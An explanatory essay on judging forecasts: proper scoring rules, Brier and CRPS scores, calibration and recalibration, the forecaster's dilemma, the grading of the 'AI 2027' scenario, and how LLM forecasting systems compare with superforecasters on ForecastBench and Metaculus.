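q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change the last term, and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q, so honesty is the best policy.

Some natural-looking scores lack this property. Suppose the official measured the distance between the probability and the outcome without squaring it. A forecaster who believed an event had a 70 percent chance would expect a score of 0.42 for reporting 70 percent and a better score, 0.30, for claiming to be certain. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50 percent is no better, because 51 percent and 99 percent then earn the same credit.

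A proper scoring rule doesn't make forecasters well informed, and it encourages honest probabilities only from those who want the best score on average. A contest with one prize rewards finishing first instead. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who tried to "maximize my probability of winning" instead of the accuracy of each answer. A forecaster can do this by assuming a particular election result and making every other forecast fit it, which might look brilliant half the time. Similarly, an official who tests 20 models on one city and keeps the one with the best score could choose a model that was just lucky, even if none was designed to gamble this way.

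### Forecasting a quantity

Asking only whether there will be at least 10 percent fewer cars loses information, because a fall of 9 percent counts as a failure and a fall of 40 percent counts the same as a fall of 10 percent. The official could instead ask for several quantiles, which are values that the outcome has a stated chance of being below.

Suppose 100,000 cars entered the centre on an average weekday before the charge. The model's 10, 50 and 90 percent quantiles for the third month are 75,000, 82,000 and 92,000. The count turns out to be 90,000.

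For a quantile at level t, the quantile score (also called the pinball loss) is t times the error if the outcome is above the forecast, and (1 − t) times the error if it is below. Here the outcome is 15,000 cars above the lowest quantile, 8,000 above the middle one and 2,000 below the highest, so the scores are 0.1 × 15,000 = 1,500, 0.5 × 8,000 = 4,000 and 0.1 × 2,000 = 200, an average of 1,900. A baseline centred on no change, with quantiles of 95,000, 100,000 and 105,000, would average about 3,670.

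The uneven weights reward forecasters for reporting the quantile they actually believe. Each car by which the outcome exceeds the 90 percent quantile adds nine times as much to the penalty as each car by which it falls short, so a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by setting that quantile where they expect the outcome to exceed it one time in ten.

The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, covers the whole distribution at once:

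CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here F(z) is the stated probability that the quantity will be z or less, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y was z or less and 0 otherwise. The expression in the integral is the Brier score for the question "Will the quantity be z or less?", so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. It is also twice the average of the quantile scores over all levels, so Lee and colleagues could approximate it from a few quantiles.

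The CRPS is in the units of the quantity being forecast, in this case cars. For a single-number forecast, it is the size of the error. If the official has many runs that each end with a traffic figure, the CRPS is the average distance between those figures and the actual figure, minus half the average distance between pairs of the runs' figures.

The choice of baseline matters here too. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an example with forecasts of average summer temperatures in Europe. The forecasts had a CRPS of 0.138 degrees. Using the spread of temperatures across all the summers as the forecast gave 0.215, so the weather model seemed to improve on the baseline by 36 percent. But summers had been getting warmer, and a simple forecast based on the previous summer scored 0.179, which reduced the improvement to 23 percent. Similarly, in a city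 where traffic was already falling before the charge, a "no change" baseline would make a simulation look better than it is.

### Calibration without knowledge

One average score doesn't show what a forecaster is doing wrong. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Suppose the official collects 100 claims from many simulations. The model gave 50 of them an 80 percent probability, and 30 of these happened. It gave the other 50 a 20 percent probability, and 10 of these happened.

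*Reliability* measures calibration and, despite the name, a lower value is better. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency, averaged over all the claims. The claims at 80 percent came true 60 percent of the time, so their squared gap is 0.2² = 0.04. The claims at 20 percent came true 20 percent of the time, so theirs is 0. Half the claims are in each group, so the average is 0.02.

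*Resolution* measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, so higher is better. It compares the frequency in each group with the overall frequency, which is 40 percent because 40 of the 100 claims came true. The groups' frequencies of 60 and 20 percent both differ from this by 20 points, so resolution is 0.2 squared, or 0.04.

*Uncertainty* is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. It depends only on how often the events happened, and the forecaster has no influence on it.

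The Brier score is therefore 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22. Scoring the 100 claims one by one gives the same result.

Now suppose another forecaster had said 40 percent every time. Exactly 40 percent of the claims came true, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated, with a reliability of 0. But its resolution is also 0, and its Brier score is 0.24. The model is overconfident but still scores better, because it tended to give higher probabilities to the claims that came true. Calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster can do this.

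Paleka and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which one of 100 cardinals will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1 percent chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10 percent to each of five favourites and 0.5 percent to everyone else. One of the five favourites wins, so the 10 percent forecasts come true 20 percent of the time, and this forecaster looks badly calibrated. The informed forecaster does get the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099, but the difference looks tiny because 99 of the 100 answers were always going to be no.

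The uncertainty term is also why Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable. A score of 0.10 would be impressive if half the events happened. If only 5 percent of them happened, it would be about twice as bad as the score from saying 5 percent every time. In a mixed set, the rare events have little effect on the average score. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with near-even odds and 50 about events with a 5 percent chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50 percent on all the near-even questions scores about 0.125. One who says 5 percent for every rare event, but cuts the score on the near-even questions from 0.25 to 0.15, gets about 0.10 and appears to be better. An official who worries mainly about rare disasters should score those questions separately.

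### Reading and correcting a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots stated probability along the bottom and actual frequency up the side, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points all lie on the diagonal. The model with 100 claims has two points. One is on the diagonal at 20 percent. The other is below the diagonal, because the claims the model gave an 80 percent probability came true only 60 percent of the time. When the stated probability is above 50 percent, a point below the diagonal means the model was too confident.

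A horizontal line at 40 percent marks the overall frequency. The points' vertical distances from the diagonal give reliability, and their vertical distances from the horizontal line give resolution. Real forecasts take many values, such as 62 or 67 percent, so the person drawing the diagram has to group them into bins. When each bin holds few forecasts, the points scatter by chance.

Once the official knows that claims this model puts at 80 percent come true 60 percent of the time, they can record the next such claim at 60 percent. Making this correction to the original 100 claims lowers their Brier score from 0.22 to 0.20. Siegert's paper shows that Murphy's reliability and resolution terms are differences between Brier scores. Reliability is how much the correction lowers the score (0.22 − 0.20), and resolution is how much lower the corrected forecasts score than a constant forecast of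 the overall frequency (0.24 − 0.20).

Zhu and Ebert, who work on checking weather forecasts, explain that statistical adjustment can always fix reliability but can't improve resolution. If a simulation gives the same probability of a lawsuit to cities that get one and cities that don't, no formula applied to that probability can distinguish the two groups.

The usual method for recalibrating LLM forecasts is *Platt scaling*. It converts a probability p to its log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), multiplies by a number a, adds a number b, and converts the result back to a probability. An a above 1 pushes forecasts towards 0 and 100 percent, an a below 1 pulls them towards the middle, and b moves them all up or down. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes choosing the a and b that give the best log score on forecasts whose outcomes are already known. For the model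 with 100 claims, a is about 0.65 and b is about −0.49, which changes a forecast of 80 percent to 60 percent and leaves one of 20 percent unchanged.

Platt scaling modestly improved the average Brier score of bots in two quarterly tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus in 2025, by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions.

The correction can also make forecasts worse. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried a fixed version of it on a forecaster built from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with a news search, and the forecaster's Brier score got 1.7 percent worse. A correction with preset numbers helps only if the forecaster has the fault it is meant to fix. With a = 1.73 and b = 0, the correction would raise the forecasts of the model with 100 claims from 80 to 92 percent on claims that come true 60 percent of the time, and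 the model's Brier score would rise from 0.22 to 0.26.

Fitting the numbers to past forecasts avoids this problem, but anyone who does so has to test them on different questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* warns that its estimates may be optimistic, because the data used for fitting may include forecasts of the test question made on other dates. The same difficulty arises if the official fits the correction to the lawsuit and tests it on the cut in the charge, because both outcomes come from one city and may share a cause.

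### Judging forecasters by disasters alone

People rarely ask whether a forecast was good until something goes wrong. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, newspapers profiled the economists who had predicted it. Judging forecasters this way gives the highest scores to those who always predict disaster.

Suppose 100 cities introduce a charge and retailers sue in 10 of them. One forecaster gives each city a 10 percent chance of a lawsuit, and an alarmist gives each city 90 percent. If a newspaper looks only at the 10 cities with lawsuits, the alarmist's Brier score is 0.01 and the other forecaster's is 0.81. Over all 100 cities, the alarmist scores 0.73 and the other forecaster 0.09.

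*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed that this also happens with quantities. The researchers simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared two forecasters. One made the best possible use of the available information. The other, the "extremist", added 2.5 to that forecast every time, a large error when only 5 percent of the outcomes are above 1.64. Over all the outcomes, the good forecaster's average squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. Among the highest 5 percent of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an average squared error of 1.61 compared with 2.12 for the good forecaster.

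This is called the forecaster's dilemma, because a forecaster who expects to be questioned only after a catastrophe does best by always predicting one. The effect disappeared when the outcomes were highly predictable, because the good forecaster then predicted the extreme ones, but court cases and council votes are rarely that predictable.

Selecting cases by outcome also makes calibrated forecasts look biased. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether anyone had predicted it. Demand on days like that will usually have exceeded the forecast, even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated over the whole year.

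The official can safely select cases by what the forecaster said, for example by checking every claim that got 80 percent or more. If extreme outcomes matter most, the official can use a version of the CRPS that counts only thresholds above a chosen level, such as a traffic jam of a certain length, but still includes the days when nothing happened. When Lerch and colleagues used one of these, the good forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575, where lower is better. For simulations, this means that the evaluation must include those that predicted a lawsuit in cities where nobody sued, which people are most likely to forget.

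### Questions that give an early answer

Eighteen months is a long time to wait for a score, and many scenarios extend decades ahead. Tetlock and Scoblic's question clusters are meant to shorten the wait. In their 2020 article, they apply the idea to four RAND scenarios for China in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. No forecaster can usefully put a probability on "triumphant China", and Scoblic notes that even the best forecasters do little better than guessing when they predict events three to five years away. They can answer narrower questions with closer dates, such as whether China would control Itu Aba, a Taiwan-held island in the South China Sea, at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10 percent in 2023, or when its international broadcaster would overtake Voice of America among African audiences.

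Forecasts can be useful before their questions resolve. If forecasters raise their estimated chance of a takeover of the island from 10 to 20 percent, a navy can use that information. One such change is weak evidence about 2050, but if the forecasts for most questions in a cluster shift toward the same scenario, planners have a reason to take it more seriously. Varied questions also make planners less likely to give one memorable event too much weight.

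An early sign is more informative when it is much more likely in one scenario than in the others. China did not take the island by the end of 2020, and its growth in 2023 was about half the figure in the question. Both results were likely even if China was heading for triumph, so they hardly count against that scenario.

For the car charge, suppose the official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the council will cut the charge and an 80 percent chance that it won't. The early sign is a claim filed by a retailers' association within three months. The official estimates that this would happen in 50 percent of the futures with a cut and in 10 percent of those without. If the association files, the chance of a cut becomes

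(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 56 percent.

If it doesn't, the chance falls to 12 percent. A sign equally likely in both futures, such as complaints in the local newspaper, would leave the chance at 20 percent, however striking it seemed.

The 50 and 10 percent figures are guesses about how lawsuits and councils are connected, and scoring the early questions doesn't test them. A simulation might predict every early sign correctly and still be wrong about what those signs lead to. The official can test the connection only by following many cities until their final outcomes are known.

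Short questions can also fail to capture what matters in a scenario. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that took up the idea of question clusters, calls this the problem of measurement in *Future Indices*. Policymakers want to know about "U.S.-China tensions", but forecasters need something they can count. Tetlock, Scoblic and the psychologist Barbara Mellers admit that making questions precise enough to settle "precludes asking 'big' questions". A cluster is a compromise, and someone still has to judge whether its questions together measure what policymakers care about.

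### How a published scenario did

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. People, not an LLM, wrote it, but it has the same form as a simulated story. It centers on an invented company and describes how AI would develop through 2027, with dates and figures. In February 2026 the group scored the part of the story that covered 2025.

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared the pace of real-world progress with the pace in the scenario. A value of 1 meant a measure was on schedule, and 0.5 meant it was moving at half the predicted speed. Overall, the group estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. It did not use a Brier score because the scenario gave a single course of events without a probability for each claim.

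Some of the scenario's predictions are easy to check. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual score reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, compared with the predicted $18 billion. A leading company was predicted to be worth $500 billion in June, and OpenAI was worth that much in October.

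The overall figure depended more on judgment. The 65 percent comes from averaging the predictions within categories such as computing power and revenue, then averaging across the categories. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The group preferred the lower figure because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considered less central. That is a sensible reason, but the group also wrote the scenario, and it chose the weights after seeing the results.

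Another choice was which version of a prediction to grade against. The prediction was about the length of coding tasks that AI systems could handle, measured by how long the tasks take people. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as predicted by one version of the group's 2025 model, but 0.66 times as fast as predicted by the graph it originally published, which contained an error. The group also predicted how much AI would speed up AI research, and later decided that its starting estimate, for early 2025, had been too high. The AI Futures Project (2026) said that this had arguably made the grade unfairly harsh.

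The predictions without numbers left even more room for interpretation. In the scenario, programming assistants took instructions through the workplace chat services Slack and Teams. The group did not find especially heavy use of this kind, but thought the prediction was correct in spirit because people were giving the assistants more independence. The group called another passage accurate but easy, since it was already true when the scenario came out. The scenario also described companies as frequently updating their models, and the group agreed that they do. One reader had taken "frequently" to mean every day or every week and would have given a lower mark, so even a clairvoyant would have had to ask what the word meant before scoring the prediction.

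The group deserves credit for publishing its calculations in a spreadsheet and for reporting an unflattering result. The grading shows that the scenario ran ahead of events on most of its measurable predictions for 2025. It can't show whether the authors were well calibrated, because they hadn't stated their confidence in each claim. It also doesn't compare the scenario with a baseline, such as a continuation of the trends from 2024, so a reader can't tell how much it added to simple extrapolation.

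The group then used the 65 percent figure to forecast when the scenario's later events would happen. It moved their dates later in proportion, and then somewhat later again to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. This assumes that the scenario has the order of events right even though it had the speed wrong, and the 2025 results are only weak evidence of that.

An outsider has graded a similar work, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", which predicted AI as capable as people by 2027. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judges three of its main predictions to be on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fall behind. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to change the criteria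 later. After two years, only the verdict on the wrong prediction is close to final, and the "on track" verdicts are themselves forecasts that someone will have to check.

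## How accurate are LLM forecasts today?

The official could skip the story and ask a forecasting system whether retailers will sue within a year. How much weight the answer deserves depends on how accurate such systems have been on other questions. The best evidence comes from live tests, in which models forecast events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in their training data.

In live tests, the best AI systems of 2026 are about as accurate as the best human forecasters. People disagree about how much of that accuracy comes from the systems themselves. Most of the test questions also resolve in much less than 18 months.

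### ForecastBench

ForecastBench compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters, people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, runs the benchmark and issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks.

A program generates half of these questions from public data series, and the institute calls them dataset questions. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots over 30 days than its recent average. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One was whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel by the end of September 2025.

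For two years, superforecasters were more accurate than LLMs. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports that in October 2025 superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081, where lower is better, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. GPT-4, released in 2023, had 0.131. Models had already overtaken the general public, whose median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year. A few months later, the gap between superforecasters and AI was 0.017, according to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds). By then the leading AI entries came from xAI, which gave its own model search tools, and the forecasting startup Cassi, which combined two of OpenAI's models.

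In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. None of these values is small enough to show a difference, but that doesn't prove the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

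The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and current systems have answered different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty, but says this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. It also says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

By October, the best AI system had almost matched the superforecasters on the benchmark's newer index, scoring 68.8 to their 68.9, according to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and LLMs without special tuning scored a little over 61. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always saying 50 percent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The best forecasters, human or AI, are still far from perfect. As Harford explains, someone could score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9 percent to every event that happened and 31.1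 percent to every event that didn't.

### Objections to the human baseline

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied eight days after the July announcement. Its reply, *Not So Fast*, objects that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with a single set of human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and barely updated their answers, although earlier research had found that teams forecast better than individuals. The company's earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, says they also had to answer many questions under severe time pressure. About eight of them answered each question, while even a basic paid project at Good Judgment uses at least 16.

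These are reasonable objections, and the institute had already admitted that the old baseline was a problem. But the human score was the median of the group's answers, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's answer. Discussion and more time might have improved the score further, but nobody can tell by how much from forecasts made in 2024.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, and Harford wrote in October that it was still collecting forecasts. Most of these objections do not apply to another contest.

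### Head to head on Metaculus

In Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, AI forecasting systems (bots) answer some of the same questions as professional forecasters, in the same weeks. Metaculus chooses the professionals for their record on its site. According to *FutureEval spring results*, ten professionals answered 99 questions in early 2026. They had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their scores on other questions, so luck on these 99 could not affect which bots it picked.

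Metaculus then combined each group's forecasts and compared the two teams. If the event in a yes-or-no question happens, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities given to "no". A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Converting the average score back into a ratio shows how much probability the bots gave to what happened, compared with the professionals.

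| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability as a share of the professionals' | Clear win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 89% | Professionals |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 91% | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 84% | Professionals |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 82% | Professionals |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% | No |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The professionals' lead of 0.26 points has a p-value of 0.935, so a gap at least that large would be very common between two equally good teams. The improvement since spring is also too small to distinguish from chance. The improvement since 2025 is large enough to distinguish from chance, because the plausible range for the spring score, −4.87 to 2.37, lies entirely above the range for April to June 2025,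 −28.63 to −11.41.

Four of the ten individual professionals still beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring. Luck strongly affects individual places in a ranking of 274 bots and ten people, so the team comparison is stronger evidence.

In its July reply to the parity claim, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's statement that the professionals had always led "by a large margin". In the spring and summer results, which came out later, they no longer led by a large margin.

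### Copying the market price

Some of the accuracy LLMs show on ForecastBench may come from market prices. For a market question, the tournament gives forecasters a recent price, and a price of 36 cents for a bet that pays a dollar implies roughly a 36 percent chance. GPT-4.5 often repeated the price as its forecast. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and Bastani and colleagues found that 26 of 122 matched exactly. They concluded that this tactic works because markets are accurate, but that its success is little evidence of the model's own forecasting ability.

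The exact matches are better evidence of copying than the high correlation, since two good forecasters will often agree. Good Judgment complains that the July announcement didn't mention the problem, and doubts that newer systems have overcome it. It also thinks many market questions are really about data. One was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which has little in common with the unfamiliar political situations its clients ask about.

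Cassi's system does more than copy the market price. It makes its own forecast, compares it with the price, and asks an LLM to review any large disagreement. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that the human forecasters also had prices for all 90 market questions they were given in 2024, and quotes a superforecaster who thought a price of 36 percent was "about right".

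Dominus also tested 527 entries, nearly all of them AI systems, against the market price. With so many tests, some entries will appear to beat the market by luck, so Dominus used a stricter standard than usual. By that standard, 442 entries did worse than the market and none did better.

The article describes this as failing to beat the price the entries were shown, but its test uses the price on the day forecasts were due. The price in the prompts was ten days older and less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 compared with 0.077. On the public leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries did better than they would have by copying that older price, though some may have done so by luck. The evidence better supports the conclusion that no entry has clearly beaten the newer price, which still matters to anyone who can look up that price for free.

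Two entries came close, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. Each beats the newer price if tested alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017, respectively). Dominus argues that testing them alone is fair because other people had already singled them out. That argument is more convincing for the superforecasters, who were the human reference from the start, than for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it already led the same leaderboard.

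The institute's own simple models, which have no search or other tools, did much better on market questions when given the market price. Without prices they scored 51.5 on the index, barely better than always saying 50 percent. With prices they scored 68.1, but repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times backtest in which an AI system did as well as the market at forecasting the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The system's explanation for one meeting included the statement that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the cut of September 2025, superforecasters kept their forecast at 100 percent while the market's was in the low 90s. They were right, but a 92 percent forecast of something that happens has a Brier score of only 0.0064, so that meeting is almost no evidence of who forecasts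 better. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, which would be stronger evidence, but this is the company's account of its own product.

Models may add more to market forecasts when the outcome is uncertain. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared ten models with 150 markets at five points in each market's life. The models were most competitive early on and when the outcome was very uncertain. Dominus likewise found that forecasters did best relative to the market when prices were near 50 percent.

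There probably won't be a market price to copy for a local car charge, so the Metaculus results are more relevant to the official than Cassi's lead on market questions.

### What a forecasting system adds to the model

A forecasting system uses an LLM together with software that finds information, prompts the LLM for several forecasts and combines them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which a system from the company FutureSearch forecast whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system started several LLM agents, gathered 212 sources and estimated a 7 percent chance after five minutes and $8 of computing. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. Their agreement is reassuring, but all three could have made the same mistake, and nobody can check before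 2040.

The simplest bots in FutureEval collect news, give it to one model with a prompt, generate five forecasts and combine them. The prompt instructs the model to state what would happen if nothing changed, then briefly describe one scenario that ends in "no" and another that ends in "yes". It also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The model therefore describes both outcomes before it gives a probability, whereas the two pages about the car charge follow only one.

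In early 2025, such a simple bot could still win if it used one of the best models. One came first in the January–March tournament, and another came second of 96 in the next. In spring 2026, the best of Metaculus's own bots came 18th of 173. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, estimates that good software around a model improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves.

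Much of this accuracy comes from search. The review reports that removing search from one system, AIA Forecaster, made its Brier score 3.6 times worse in a live test. Some of the benefit could come from finding other people's forecasts, because a search for election news will often also return betting odds. No search provider has been consistently better than the others, though bots that used more providers tended to score higher.

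Combining forecasts helps because some errors cancel out, but only if the forecasters are good. In spring 2026, the best bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In summer, the team of ten scored −0.26, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Averaging many runs of a weak simulation likewise removes random variation but not errors that all the runs share.

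Giving the model more time to reason also seems to help. Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored better at the higher setting. The eight comparisons used the same questions, so they are not fully independent.

### Are the probabilities calibrated?

A system can be as accurate as people on average and still give probabilities that are too high or too low. Researchers often measure this with *expected calibration error* (ECE). They group forecasts by stated probability, find the gap between each group's average forecast and how often its events happened, and average the gaps. In the earlier example of 100 claims, half the forecasts were 20 points too high and half were exactly right, so the ECE was 0.10.

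Results for recent models conflict. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five leading models on 300 Kalshi prediction-market questions whose answers the researchers already knew. All five were overconfident, with an ECE between 0.12 and 0.40, and only one had a better Brier score than the base rate. In a live test with 1,367 events, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that strong models typically had an ECE of 0.05 or less, and that even the weaker ones were better calibrated than the market.

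Models can also be too cautious. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that moving its system's forecasts closer to 0 or 100 percent improved the Brier score, especially for forecasts of 20 to 40 percent and 60 to 80 percent. A similar correction made Yuan and colleagues' more recent system worse. Cassi does not recalibrate its forecasts because it finds current models broadly well calibrated already.

Overconfidence seems to be worst for events that a model rates as likely. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were reasonably calibrated on events they gave less than a 10 percent chance but overconfident on events they rated as likely. Events that one small model rated as nearly certain happened half the time. For scenarios, this is more worrying than overconfidence about unlikely events, because a story consists mainly of things its writer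 has decided will happen.

Calibration also depends on the subject. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), every model tested was overconfident on yes-or-no and date questions about science, including two that were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports that its system tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket but underconfident on questions generated from DBnomics, a database of statistics. Averaging results from the two sources could hide these errors and make the system look well calibrated.

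Human crowds have a similar problem. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were biased in some high-stakes areas.

The official therefore can't apply a standard discount to a model's forecasts. An 80 percent forecast might need to be lowered, raised or left alone, and the only way to find out is to check the system's record on similar questions.

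### Training on questions with known answers

Developers can also train a model to forecast. The model answers a question many times, receives a reward based on the Brier score of each answer, and becomes more likely to produce the kind of reasoning that led to better scores. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the model gets the highest average reward over many questions by reporting its actual probability estimates.

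In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model this way. It matched or exceeded the accuracy of larger models such as OpenAI's o1, and its calibration improved greatly.

*Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a small model on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions and let it do its own searches during training. Calibration improved by 30 to 40 percent, and the model learned to make 2.25 searches per attempt instead of 3.8. It scored 0.254 on the study's version of the Brier score, compared with 0.256 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.5, a negligible difference on 265 questions. It did so at about 5 percent of the cost.

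Such training can reward bad reasoning, because each question has only one outcome. If an event with a 10 percent chance happens, a model that gave it 90 percent gets a large reward, which reinforces whatever bad argument produced the number. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that rewarding single outcomes can encourage reasoning that merely rationalizes them. Over many questions, the luck in the probability scores averages out, but nobody scores the explanations, so a calibrated system could still give wrong reasons.

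### Forecasts of AI progress

Superforecasters and subject experts both underestimated AI progress in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 participants. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall.

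The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had passed that by July. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, and they reached 94 percent by September.

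The "AI 2027" scenario made the opposite error for 2025. It predicted much faster progress than most people expected, and actual progress fell in between, at about 65 percent of the predicted speed.

These misses aren't independent, because faster progress than expected pushes up both revenue and test scores. They are still a reason to be careful about relying on a good general record. Superforecasters do well partly by assuming that things will change slowly, which makes their forecasts worse when something changes fast. An LLM system that follows a similar rule could make the same mistake.

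Good Judgment's chief executive, Warren Hatch, has argued that people will keep an advantage when data are sparse and conditions are changing, because machines are "backward looking by definition". AI progress was such a subject, and superforecasters like his company's predicted it less accurately than experts did. A simple trend line did better on one question, which was when AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench. In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues extrapolated from past scores that this would happen in November 2026, and the institute announced in July that it probably had.

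### From short questions to an 18-month story

Most of this evidence concerns events a few weeks or months away. The questions in the spring FutureEval tournament all resolved between January and May 2026. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years away, but only resolved questions can count, and Good Judgment notes that these are mostly the ones with the shortest time horizons.

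Accuracy can fall quickly as models forecast further ahead. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026) gave models past data series and asked them to continue the numbers. Over short periods, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat a simple rule that repeats the last season's pattern, but it did 7.1 percent worse than the rule over medium periods and 4.9 percent worse over long ones. Information about known influences on the numbers reduced the model's overall error by 40.7 percent, though it helped less further ahead. The test used past data, but the official has a similar problem with traffic. A model might predict next month's count well and still be no more accurate than last year's figure for the month after next winter.

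Astral Codex Ten is generally positive about AI forecasters but questions their forecasts of long-term, society-wide and very strange events. Its writer asked two systems for the probability of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and they gave 1 and 2.2 percent. The writer, who supports such a treaty, admitted to discounting these forecasts, partly because the systems have little record on such questions. That may be right, but people will be tempted to discount any forecast they dislike for the same reason.

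The live tests give the official a reason to take seriously a good system's estimate of how likely a retailers' association is to sue over the car charge within three months. They give less support to its estimate of how likely the charge is to be cut after 18 months, and hardly any to the full sequence of events in the two pages. The tournaments score one event at a time, so a system could be well calibrated on lawsuits and on cuts but still be wrong about how often they occur together, or whether one causes the other.

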